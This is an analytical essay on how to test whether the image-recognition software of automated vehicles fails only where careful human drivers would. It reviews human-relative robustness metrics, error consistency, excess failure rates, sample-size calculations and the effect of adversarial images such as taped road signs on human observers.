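The VIF calculation splits the picture into bands of coarse and fine detail. In each band, it models the damage as a weaker signal plus random noise, then adds a fixed amount of noise to represent the limits of human sight. In a band that keeps its full signal, the information is proportional to log₂(1 + signal/noise). If the signal has a strength of 15 and the noise of human sight has a strength of 1, the original holds log₂(16) = 4 units of information. Damage that adds noise of strength 4 leaves log₂(1 + 15/5) = 2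 units, so VIF is 0.5 and Δv is 0.5. For Δv to reach 0.9, the added noise needs a strength of about 46, which is about three times the signal.

A Δv of 0.9 therefore means heavy damage, but the picture may still be recognisable. Hu, Marsso and colleagues illustrate the scale with frost in a poster for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. At 0.005 the frost is minimal, at 0.71 it is a reasonable test for software, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

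VIF works for blur, noise, contrast changes and other damage that resembles weakening the signal and adding noise. Tape on a stop sign instead replaces one part of the picture. The formula would probably return a low Δv because most of the photograph is untouched, and the result would be much the same whether the tape covered a blank patch of the sign or the middle of the word.

### Two requirements

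The first requirement is *correctness-preservation*. Let *m* be the program's accuracy and *c* the largest Δv at which people are still as accurate as on the originals. Then:

*m*(altered photographs with Δv ≤ *c*) ≥ *m*(original photographs)

To check this, a tester needs to know what is really in each photograph. The second requirement, *prediction-preservation*, avoids that expense because it compares the program's answers only with one another. Let *s* be the share of photographs for which the program gives the same answer before and after the change, and *p* the largest Δv at which people's answers are still stable. Then:

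*s*(pairs with Δv ≤ *p*) ≥ *s*(pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

Here ε is a very small change. The researchers use the agreement on the least altered pairs as their target, because comparing a picture with itself would always give 100%, which might be unattainable.

The paper's illustration uses three photographs and six brightened copies. The image classifier ResNet50 correctly classifies one third of the originals and one third of the copies, so it meets the correctness requirement. Its classification stays the same for all three of the least altered copies but for only five of the six copies overall, so it fails the prediction requirement.

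A program that is wrong about two photographs in three can thus satisfy correctness-preservation, because the requirement compares its accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on clean ones. Even a program that answers "no car" to everything would meet both requirements as written, because its accuracy stays equally low however thick the frost and its answer never changes. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to derive the human-equivalence rule from the method. A careful driver sees nearly every pedestrian on a clear day, so software that detects 80% of them in clear weather and 80% through frost is well below the driver in both. The human data determine how much damage the test may include, but the pass mark does not depend on people's accuracy. A tester could close the gap by adding a minimum accuracy on clean images.

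### Two thousand people and a fifth of a second

To choose the kinds of image damage, Hu and colleagues started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which conditions can disrupt computer vision, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image can represent. Of the 50 image alterations available in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list and 31 could vary continuously. Keeping only one alteration per hazard left eight. A follow-up paper, *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022), addresses how to make this choice systematically. In the example on the poster, the method matches a hazard description such as "frost on the windshield" to an alteration that adds artificial frost.

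About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose between "car" and "not car". For each alteration, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. They collected five answers for every picture, 80,000 in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed the qualification test or the sanity checks.

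To find the thresholds, they sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to find where people's accuracy, or the stability of their answers, first dropped significantly. They did this for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and for four of the alterations on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller and blurrier pictures.

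| Alteration | ImageNet, correctness (*c*) | ImageNet, prediction (*p*) | CIFAR-10, correctness (*c*) | CIFAR-10, prediction (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
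| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 in its running text but 0.87 for both in its table, and it does not explain the difference. A tester who used 0.8 would leave out the most heavily altered photographs that people can still manage, and software is probably most likely to fail on those.

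The contrast thresholds for ImageNet are odd because people stayed accurate up to 0.77, but their answers became unstable at 0.28. Accuracy could have stayed level because answers that changed from right to wrong were offset by as many that changed from wrong to right. Another possible cause is the baseline for stability, which comes from the least altered 5% of pairs, or 50 pairs per alteration. The baseline also includes ordinary disagreement between people, since nobody saw both versions of a photograph.

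The thresholds also depend on the photographs. The threshold for JPEG compression is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figures can't safely be applied to images from a car's camera. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets containing 60% of the ImageNet pictures gave statistically indistinguishable results, so a tester can reuse the thresholds for new photographs of the same kind. They suggest that one set of human data could be used for all road scenes from the same area, taken with cameras of similar quality.

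The test also differed from driving. Participants looked for a car in a still photograph on a screen, whereas a driver watches a moving scene, usually for longer than the 200 milliseconds they were given, and knows where on the road to expect a sign. At 60 km/h a car travels 3.3 m in that time, and even the first UN driver model allows twice as long to evaluate a risk. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with software fair, since people with unlimited time can look again and reason about what they see. But the legal comparison is with a driver who does have some time, and longer exposures would probably raise the thresholds and make the test harder for the software. The choice of task, on the other hand, may have made the thresholds too high. Telling a car from everything else is much easier than telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign, and people would probably tolerate less damage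 if they had to read the number. The experiment therefore does not supply the comparison with representative drivers that the British draft principles call for.

### Why no model passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They attribute this to training data that did not cover the human-tolerated range. The statistical test also contributed much to this result.

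For each check, they drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and altered each photograph at random within the range. They then subtracted the accuracy on the altered copies from the accuracy on the originals and called the result the *reliability distance*. A distance of zero or less meets the requirement. To be 95% confident that the requirement was met, they added 1.645 times the standard deviation to the distance and required the total to be zero or less.

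ResNet50 was 99.53% accurate on the originals and 99.08% accurate with Gaussian noise, which looks like random speckle. The distance was therefore 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It fails on prediction-preservation as well, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

Most of the 0.0145 comes from the uncertainty. A model that was equally accurate on noisy and clean photographs would have a distance of 0 and a total of 0.0100, so it would fail too. To pass with this standard deviation, a model has to be a full percentage point more accurate with noise than without. ResNet50 could not have done this, because it was already within 0.47 points of a perfect score. Perfect answers on the noisy photographs would also have reduced the standard deviation, but by the usual formula for proportions the model would still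 have needed to gain about 0.6 points. The program that always answers "no car" would easily pass the prediction test, since its answers never change and its standard deviation is zero.

Larger batches would reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. Allowing a small, stated loss of accuracy would be more practical. If the test allowed a loss of one percentage point, ResNet50 would pass on correctness with batches of about 170 photographs, provided its accuracy stayed the same and the standard deviation shrank with the square root of the batch size.

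The method also treats people and software differently when the data are inconclusive. A drop in accuracy that might be chance counts as no drop for people, which extends the tolerated range, but a drop of that kind makes the software fail. ResNet50's loss of 0.45 points is smaller than its standard deviation, so it would have counted as no loss under the rule for people. A regulator might want this strictness, since the manufacturer ought to bear the burden of proof, but it makes "no model passed" weak evidence that the models perform worse than people.

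Some failures are too large to be explained by statistical error. On CIFAR-10, a model called RLAT was 99.36% accurate on the original images and 91.33% accurate after contrast changes that people tolerated. An unmodified standard model lost almost six percentage points under JPEG compression. The ImageNet models lost half a point or less in nearly every case, and a few slightly exceeded the target for prediction-preservation.

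Hu and colleagues also argue that their two requirements expose weaknesses that ordinary accuracy benchmarks miss. Under JPEG compression, RLAT ranks first of seven models on the benchmark but only fifth on correctness-preservation. This supports their claim and is also the main evidence that a model can be accurate but inconsistent. The prediction-preservation figures are less reliable. RLAT's accuracy falls from 99.27% to 94.43%, so at least 4.8% of its answers must have changed. But the same table gives 97.73% as the share of answers it kept over the same range of damage, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

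### Random damage and chosen damage

As worded, the requirement covers every image change that leaves people's decisions unaffected, including an adversarial attack too faint to see. The test, however, uses random changes and averages the results. Hu and colleagues say they are interested in typical cases rather than corner cases, so this limit is deliberate, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use the method against attackers.

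Random changes to an image are a poor substitute for chosen ones, as a simple case shows. A program might classify images by adding up *n* colour values, each multiplied by a weight, with all the weights of similar size. If every value changes by the same tiny amount, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and their combined effect grows with √*n*. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way, and the effect then grows with *n*. A photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values, so the attacker's change is about 390 times as strong as a typical random one, yet a person would see at most faint speckle in either version. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same reasoning explains much of their vulnerability to chosen changes.

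The ResNet50 check used 10,000 randomly altered photographs, and a random alteration would almost never match the one an attacker would choose. Even if one did, average accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A model could therefore pass the check comfortably and still be easy for an attacker to fool.

People would also fail a stricter rule that required the answer to stay the same for every original and every altered copy with Δv up to the threshold. The human thresholds are averages over many photographs, and an attacker allowed a Δv of 0.84 could frost over the car and leave the sky clear. Nobody would see the car, but software that missed it would fail the rule. A worst-case version of the human-equivalence rule therefore needs evidence of how people respond to the attacks themselves, which tests with random frost cannot provide.

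### Finding an object and naming it

A car needs to know where things are as well as what they are. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to *object detection*, in which software draws a box around each object and labels it. They split the task into two steps, finding the object (localisation) and naming what is in the box (classification), and split the score in the same way:

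precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given correct localisation

Precision is the share of the software's reports that are right. If a detector draws 100 boxes, places 90 of them properly, and labels 81 of those 90 correctly, its precision is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Calculating these two factors does not require access to the software's internals.

Localisation and classification each have their own human-tolerated range and their own requirement, and a detector that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for the whole task. The project's supplementary page *Reliability Requirements* proves this by using the smaller of the two steps' thresholds as the threshold for the whole task. At that level of damage, each step must do at least as well as on the original images, so the product of their scores cannot fall. However, a detector can meet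 the overall requirement without meeting both individual ones. For example, if localisation drops from 0.9 to 0.8 while classification rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the product stays at 0.72.

Precision alone would be a poor safety measure, because a detector that reports one pedestrian correctly and misses nine has perfect precision. The human thresholds for detection therefore also use *recall*, the share of real objects found. The researchers estimate a tolerated range of image change for each measure and use the smaller range.

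They again recruited people on Mechanical Turk, this time for frost and brightness, and gave them the steps as separate tasks. One task was for *instance segmentation*, where software traces the exact outline of each object. According to the supplementary page *Human Experiment*, participants in this task received the box and the label and only had to draw the outline. Reusing the localisation and classification results this way can cut the experiment time by a third.

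The team checked 13 widely used detectors. Two had the same average precision for detecting people (0.39), a score that combines precision and recall. But when scored from 0 to 1 on how far they met their requirements, the first got 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second got 0.81 and 0.73. Average precision alone would not have shown this difference, which could matter on the road. A car can still brake for a pedestrian it has found but labelled "cyclist". Finding a stop sign doesn't help if the car labels it "speed limit", and the taped-sign attack causes this kind of labelling failure.

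### Comparing the software with people's scores

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the software's accuracy with people's, which the original requirements never did. Its 7,718 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but chose among 16 categories instead of answering the car question. They gave about 70,000 answers on damaged photographs, covering 14 kinds of damage, and 50,000 on originals.

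They plot accuracy against Δv for people and for each model, from an untouched photograph at 0 to total distortion at 1. The area under the curve is the overall robustness score, so every level of damage counts equally. Two further numbers compare the curves:

- The *human-relative model robustness index* is 1 minus the area by which people lead the model, divided by the whole area under the human curve. It reaches 1 when people are ahead nowhere.
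- The *model robustness superiority index* is the area by which the model leads people, divided by the whole area under the model's curve.

Suppose people are 95% accurate up to a Δv of 0.8 and 40% accurate beyond it, while a model scores 85% and 50%. The area under the human curve is 0.84, and the area under the model's is 0.78. People lead by 0.10 over four fifths of the scale, an area of 0.08, so the first index is 1 − 0.08/0.84 = 0.90. The model leads by 0.10 over the remaining fifth, an area of 0.02, so the second is 0.02/0.78 = 0.03. Keeping the two indices separate is useful for the human-equivalence rule, which concerns only what people can still see, so a model should get no credit for doing well on photographs that people can no longer make out.

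None of the 21 models matched human accuracy across the full range of Gaussian noise, although three answered at least as consistently as people. Those three were also more accurate than people above a Δv of about 0.85, where human accuracy drops sharply. The gap between people and models was widest for blur. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the gap is for current systems.

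Shen and colleagues also found that a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, had made the models look better than they were. It damages photographs at five fixed settings for each kind of corruption. When the researchers divided the Δv scale into 40 equal parts, ImageNet-C's motion-blurred pictures covered only a third of them, while the researchers' own pictures covered 97%. Retraining on about 12,000 photographs with continuously varying levels of damage helped considerably. For one standard ResNet50, it raised the human-relative index for accuracy under glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, from 0.57 to 0.77.

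The human results for some kinds of image damage were statistically indistinguishable. Four types of noise formed one group and five types of blur another, so a tester could measure people on one type from each group and reuse the curve for the rest. This would save a lot of money, but the software must still be tested on every type, because most models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, even though the two affected participants in the same way.

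Poor models no longer pass under the new indices. A program that always answered "no car", or always chose the same one of the 16 categories, would score very low. The indices don't measure robustness to attackers, because Shen and colleagues deliberately measure average rather than worst-case performance. Their human curve also represents the average participant who passed the checks, not the careful and competent driver described in law. And because the curves combine many photographs, a model and a group of people can both be 90% accurate at some level of damage but make their mistakes on entirely different pictures. Detecting this would require comparing their errors image by image.

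## Testing whether a system fails only where people fail

To compare errors image by image, a tester shows the same scenes to the machine and to people and pairs their answers. Each scene has one of four outcomes: both read it correctly, both misread it, only the machine misreads it, or only the human does. The human-equivalence rule allows errors that both make but forbids errors that only the machine makes.

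### Two systems with the same accuracy

The *excess failure rate* measures violations of the rule directly:

excess failure rate = scenes that only the machine gets wrong ÷ all scenes

Suppose a tester shows 2,000 road signs, some with tape on them, to two systems and a human reference. The human reads 96.5% of the signs correctly, and each system reads 95.5% correctly.

| | System A | System B |
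|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,880 | 1,843 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 3 |
| Only the machine wrong | 50 | 87 |
| Only the human wrong | 30 | 67 |
| Excess failure rate | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.48 | about 0 |

The two systems are equally accurate, but A breaks the rule 50 times and B 87 times. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.8–3.2% for A and 3.5–5.2% for B.

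*Error consistency* measures whether two observers err on the same items more often than their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with image classifiers. It is an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between raters. If the machine's accuracy is *p*ₘ and the human's is *p*ₕ, two observers who err independently will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the scenes:

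expected agreement = *p*ₘ*p*ₕ + (1 − *p*ₘ)(1 − *p*ₕ)

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For both systems, the agreement expected if their errors were independent of the human's is 0.955 × 0.965 + 0.045 × 0.035 = 0.923. System A agrees with the human on 1,920 of the 2,000 scenes, or 0.960, so κ = 0.037/0.077 = 0.48. System B's agreement with the human is 0.923, so its κ is about 0. It shares three errors with the human, about as many as expected from independent errors.

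The correction for chance is necessary because accurate observers agree on most scenes even when they make different errors. As Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of items even if they never make the same mistake.

However, kappa should not be the pass mark. A hypothetical System C reads all 70 of the human's problem signs correctly but misreads 20 others. Its excess failure rate is 1%, the lowest of the three, but its κ is slightly below zero. Kappa falls when a machine succeeds where people fail, which the rule allows. A perfect system would comply fully with the rule but have a κ of 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ with people necessarily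 approaches 0.

The two measures are tied together by the accuracies:

excess failure rate = ½ × [(*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ) + (1 − κ)(1 − expected agreement)]

For System A this is ½ × (0.01 + 0.52 × 0.077) = 0.025. So if two systems are equally accurate, the one with the higher κ always breaks the rule less often. A system that is less accurate than people must break the rule at a rate at least equal to the gap in accuracy, which is 1% here, no matter how similar its errors are to people's.

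A tester could lower the excess failure rate by adding signs that nobody can read. Two thousand of them would halve A's rate to 1.25% without any change in the system. It is therefore sensible to also report the failure rate among only the scenes that the human got right, which is 2.6% for A and 4.5% for B. Adding unreadable signs doesn't change this second rate, but adding very easy signs would still lower both rates.

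The correct answers must also not depend on people's judgement of the pictures. People usually label test data by looking at the recordings, and *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists these labellers' disagreements and mistakes among the sources of uncertainty in perception. If a disguise fools the labeller, the tester will mark a system wrong for identifying the object correctly. This is easy to avoid with taped signs, because whoever applied the tape knows which sign is under it.

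### Do machines and people make the same mistakes?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, mostly did not fail on the same pictures as people. The people had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chosen among 16 categories. On one set of 1,280 pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average κ between two people was 0.331, while the κ between people and the widely used network ResNet-50 was 0.068. The κ between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012, was slightly higher at 0.080. The networks were far more like one another. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system.

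The 2021 follow-up was much larger, with 85,120 answers from 90 people, 17 sets of altered images and 52 models. Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models had become more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people had only a fifth of a second to look. The models still erred on different images from people, though in many cases this difference was smaller for models trained on more data.

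Neither result depended on which sample was drawn, but finer comparisons did. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) resampled the 2021 answers thousands of times and recalculated κ each time. People remained more consistent with one another than with the models, but each model's 95% interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%, because κ depends on errors and good observers make few of them. In the invented example, System A's κ could still be anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.58 even with 2,000 signs. With 160 signs, a common size for these experiments, System A would make about seven errors and the human about six.

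Careful drivers read far more than 75% of road signs correctly, so a set of signs hard enough to give a stable κ will not be representative of signs on the road. A tester probably needs two sets, one of realistic difficulty to measure the excess failure rate and a harder one to test whether the system and drivers misread the same signs.

Newer models are closer to people, though how much closer depends on the images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on huge collections of web images, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. It had only one human answer per image, so one participant's momentary slip counted the same as an error everyone would make.

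Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 human data, sorting 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently close to people, but no model approached the agreement that people had with one another. On some badly distorted pictures, the κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero. People tended to fail on the same pictures under mild distortion, but their failures varied more from person to person under heavy distortion. One driver's misreading of a badly damaged sign is therefore weak evidence that other drivers would misread it, so it does little to excuse a machine that makes the same error.

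In the most recent measurements, reported in *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including commercial models from 2026, on 80 black silhouettes of objects for which answers from ten people already existed. The models were more accurate than the people in 34 cases. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the average κ between two people, and the median κ of the other 30 was 78% of that average. Accuracy was a poor guide to which models would err like people, since accuracy and κ ranked 37% of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

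That is far from the near-zero values of 2020, although silhouettes were already the most favourable images for machines then. Eighty images is also well below what Klein and colleagues recommend, so which four models lead may not mean much. The more useful finding for the human-equivalence rule is that a model can be more accurate than people and still make errors that they don't. Tests on silhouettes can't show whether those errors would include misreading a taped stop sign.

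### Fairness to the machine and fairness to the driver

The result of a paired test depends heavily on how the tester treats the person and the machine. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and child psychology to this problem. *Competence* is what a creature or system knows, and *performance* is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They have some grasp of falling, but their poor control of their hands hides it. Firestone thinks that many comparisons of people with machines similarly mistake poor performance for a lack of competence, and suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or choosing a suitable task for each.

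His aim is to find out whether people and machines process images in similar ways. A regulator has a different aim, so some of the remedies don't apply. If a car's camera is too coarse to resolve a sign, the car has misread the sign, even if its software would have recognised a sharper picture. The test should include the machine's limits, because they are also present on the road, but not limits that only the experiment imposes. Any handicap that people have in the laboratory but not behind a windscreen will lower the human score, and some of the machine's violations will then be wrongly counted as errors that people share.

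The short viewing time is an obvious handicap of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, gave people only a fifth of a second, but a driver travelling at 60 km/h who can first make out a sign from 50 m has three seconds to look at it. If a disguise fools people only when they have a fifth of a second, it should not excuse an error by a car that also had three seconds.

The size and sharpness of the displayed image also affect the comparison. In the 2021 laboratory, each picture filled three degrees of the visual field, about as much as a sign 75 cm wide does from 14 m. A photograph of the same sign taken from 50 m may be a blur on a monitor even though the real sign would be legible at that distance. With digital attacks, the display can instead give people an advantage. Firestone mentions image changes too small for an ordinary display to reproduce, so participants see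 the original picture and cannot be fooled by the changes.

Video would be closer to driving than still images, but the test would have to define what counts as a machine error. At 30 frames a second, a three-second approach gives the software 90 images of the sign. The test could count a single misread frame as a failure, or only a wrong answer that lasts long enough to affect the driving. A person watching the same clip gives one answer at the end, so the fairest comparison is with the answer the car would act on.

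The result also depends on who takes part. The draft British principles specify comparison with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Geirhos and colleagues chose to collect many answers from each of a few observers with tested eyesight, in a darkened room, rather than recruit a large crowd online. This produces clean data about how vision works, but a claim about drivers in general needs many drivers. The tester may reasonably exclude people who fail an attention check, but excluding people because they misread the altered signs would be circular, since only those who read the signs correctly would remain.

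Participants who know someone has tampered with the signs will look for tape, which drivers don't normally do. They will also work it out if half of the signs have tape on them, so most of the scenes have to be ordinary. The scenes should also show the street around the sign. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* observes, a driver looking out for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know, whereas an algorithm has only the skills it has been trained to develop. A driver who sees what looks like an 80 sign outside a school will doubt it, but cropping the picture to the sign removes the reason for doubt. The human sessions have to be short because, as the same paper notes, people tire and algorithms do not.

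The hardest of these choices is deciding what counts as being fooled. Firestone describes an experiment in which people saw meaningless patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When they had to choose from the classifier's labels, they picked its answer more often than chance. Presumably few of them would have called a pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle" without the prompt. Similarly, a driver who would have said "a stop sign that somebody has vandalised" could look fooled if forced to choose between "stop" and "speed limit". The test should offer that answer as well as "can't tell". A driver who can't tell can slow down, and a machine that reports its uncertainty in time for the car to slow down should get equal credit.

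Making the answers comparable can still take some work, because a classifier usually produces a probability for each label and a person gives one reply. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) dealt with this in a test on pictures that fall between a duck and a rabbit. For every classifier, the researchers simulated 19 machine participants to match their 19 people, then fitted the same type of response curve to each.

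The four outcomes also don't distinguish between different wrong answers. If drivers read a disguised 30 sign as 40 and the car reads it as 80, the table counts this as a shared error. Xu and colleagues supplement κ with *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. A safety test could also excuse the car's error only if it is no more dangerous than the drivers'.

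The choice of scenes can also favour one side. Firestone recounts a study that tested object recognition using small patches of pictures, which the researchers had chosen by testing people. People recognised the objects until the patches reached a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. The researchers took this for a basic difference in how people and networks see, but when others let the networks select the patches, the networks showed the same collapse. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn that experimenters' human point of view can bias how they interpret such results. In adversarial attacks the selection is deliberate, because the attacker looks for scenes that only the machine will misread. A high excess failure rate on those scenes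 is a fair result as long as it is not presented as the rate for ordinary roads.

### How many drivers and how many scenes

Five correct readings of a taped sign by five drivers are only weak evidence that any careful driver would read it correctly. If only 55% of drivers could read the sign, five random drivers would still all get it right about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. When all *n* drivers in a random sample read the sign correctly, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of drivers who can read it is above 0.05^(1/*n*).

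| Correct answers, with no errors | Share of drivers who can read the sign, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 55% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

Showing that at least 95% of drivers can read the sign requires 59 correct answers from 59 drivers. If one driver gets it wrong, it requires 92 out of 93.

Someone also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose that a machine's error counts as a violation only when 59 drivers out of 59 have read the sign. If 98% of all drivers can read it, the chance that all 59 will succeed is 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%, so 70% of the machine's errors on such signs would not count as violations. A regulator who wants the manufacturer to carry the burden of proof could instead count every error as a violation unless the manufacturer shows that a stated share of drivers would have made it too.

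If a system's true excess failure rate were 0.1%, a tester would see no excess failures in 3,000 scenes about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). About 3,000 scenes without an excess failure therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one excess failure occurs, about 4,740 scenes are needed to show the same. A system has to be considerably better than the limit to pass reliably. With a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 scenes without an excess failure only 22% of the time.

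Showing each of 3,000 scenes to 59 drivers would require 177,000 answers, more than twice the 80,000 that Hu and colleagues collected to find the human-tolerated range. Most of these answers are unnecessary, because an excess failure requires a machine error. The tester can run the machine first and show drivers the scenes it got wrong, mixed with ordinary scenes so that the drivers don't become suspicious. If the machine misreads 20 of the 3,000 scenes, drivers need to give 1,180 answers on those, plus their answers on the ordinary scenes. However, the tester can then no longer calculate κ, because nobody knows how drivers would have done on the scenes they weren't shown.

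These figures assume that the scenes are independent draws from the situations the tester wants to make a claim about. Three thousand frames from one drive past one sign are closer to a single scene. A flawless result on dry summer roads gives no statistical support to a claim about wet roads in November. Czarnecki and Salay list poor coverage of situations during development separately from differences between those situations and the ones on the road, such as a camera that has slipped out of alignment.

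An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by choosing a disguise that fools the system. Suppose the tester applies tape at random to 3,000 signs, and one layout in 10,000 fools the system every time. The test has a 74% chance of missing that layout, which is the only one the attacker needs. To test for attacks, the tester has to run an attack method against the system for each sign and count how often it produces a disguise that fools the system but not people. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to attackers who use that method with the same effort and knowledge of the system.

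### A place in the safety case

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for connecting perception test results, measured as percentages of images, to a vehicle's safety case, which concerns crashes. It begins with a dangerous situation, such as a car waiting to turn left in front of oncoming traffic. Engineers then work out which sequences of misreadings would cause a crash in that situation, because missing a vehicle in a single frame may do no harm. They set limits on how often the situation arises, how often such a sequence occurs and how often a crash results, and combine these into a limit on crashes. Test results serve as evidence for the rates of misreading.

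With invented numbers for a stop sign, the calculation might look like this. One junction in 10,000 has an altered sign, the car misreads one altered sign in 1,000, and one misreading in 20 ends in a crash:

0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 crashes per billion junctions

The excess failure rate can't serve as the middle number in the calculation, because a crash counts even if a careful driver would also have misread the sign. The calculation must use the machine's total error rate, which is 4.5% for System A, rather than the excess rate of 2.5%. The excess failure rate should be reported alongside the calculation, as evidence for the separate claim that the perception system does at least as well as a careful and competent driver in the tested scenes. The UN regulation and the draft British principles are both based on such a comparison, though neither requires it at the level of perception.

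Multiplying average rates can also mislead when an attacker chooses the sign. If the attacker has found a disguise that always works on this model of car, the middle number becomes 1 and the crash rate rises a thousandfold, to 5 per million junctions. Every car with the same software would misread that sign until someone removed the tape.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, suggest how to word the requirement that such a test would support. They build on AMLAS, a guidance framework for machine learning safety cases, and attach a defined set of conditions to every performance requirement. In their example, the software must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away in all listed conditions. A human-equivalent requirement for stop signs could cover every sign that at least 95%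 of careful and competent drivers identify from 50 m. The software would have to identify those signs from the same distance, with an excess failure rate below 0.1%, under a stated list of conditions and attack methods.

The list would need to describe attacks in more detail than the table of camera problems does. The table grades lens scratches as normal, low or high, with the boundary set by whether the software can still detect objects, but it records "malicious attacks" only as false or true.

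## What adversarial images do to human observers

The human-equivalence rule excuses a machine's error if careful people would make it too, so we need to know how often adversarial attacks mislead people. Since 2018, several thousand people have viewed adversarial images in experiments, and the published conclusions seem to conflict. Differences in the participants' tasks explain much of the disagreement.

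The weakest effect is a bias in a forced choice. A participant who must call a picture a cat or a dog picks the attacker's answer a little more often than chance, perhaps without believing it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found this bias when people had only a glimpse of each picture, and *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found it even when people could look for as long as they liked. A participant can also correctly guess which label a program gave to a picture, which involves no mistake about the picture itself. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this ability, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputed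 how well people had done. Only a misidentification, where someone looks at an altered picture of a dog and reports a crab, would excuse a machine under the rule. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported many misidentifications of this kind.

Most such studies limit how far an attack may change any single colour value. Each pixel of a digital picture has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a limit of 8 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8.

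| Study | People | Viewing time | Size of change | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 levels (40 in one condition) | Choose between two categories | More errors than with the same change upside down |
| Zhou and Firestone | 1,800 | Until they answered | Varied; many pictures were meaningless patterns | Guess the machine's label | 74% right with two labels (chance 50%) |
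| Dujmović and colleagues | 200 in the first of five experiments | Picture and labels together | Meaningless patterns | Choose among four similar labels | 28.5% agreed with the machine (chance 25%) |
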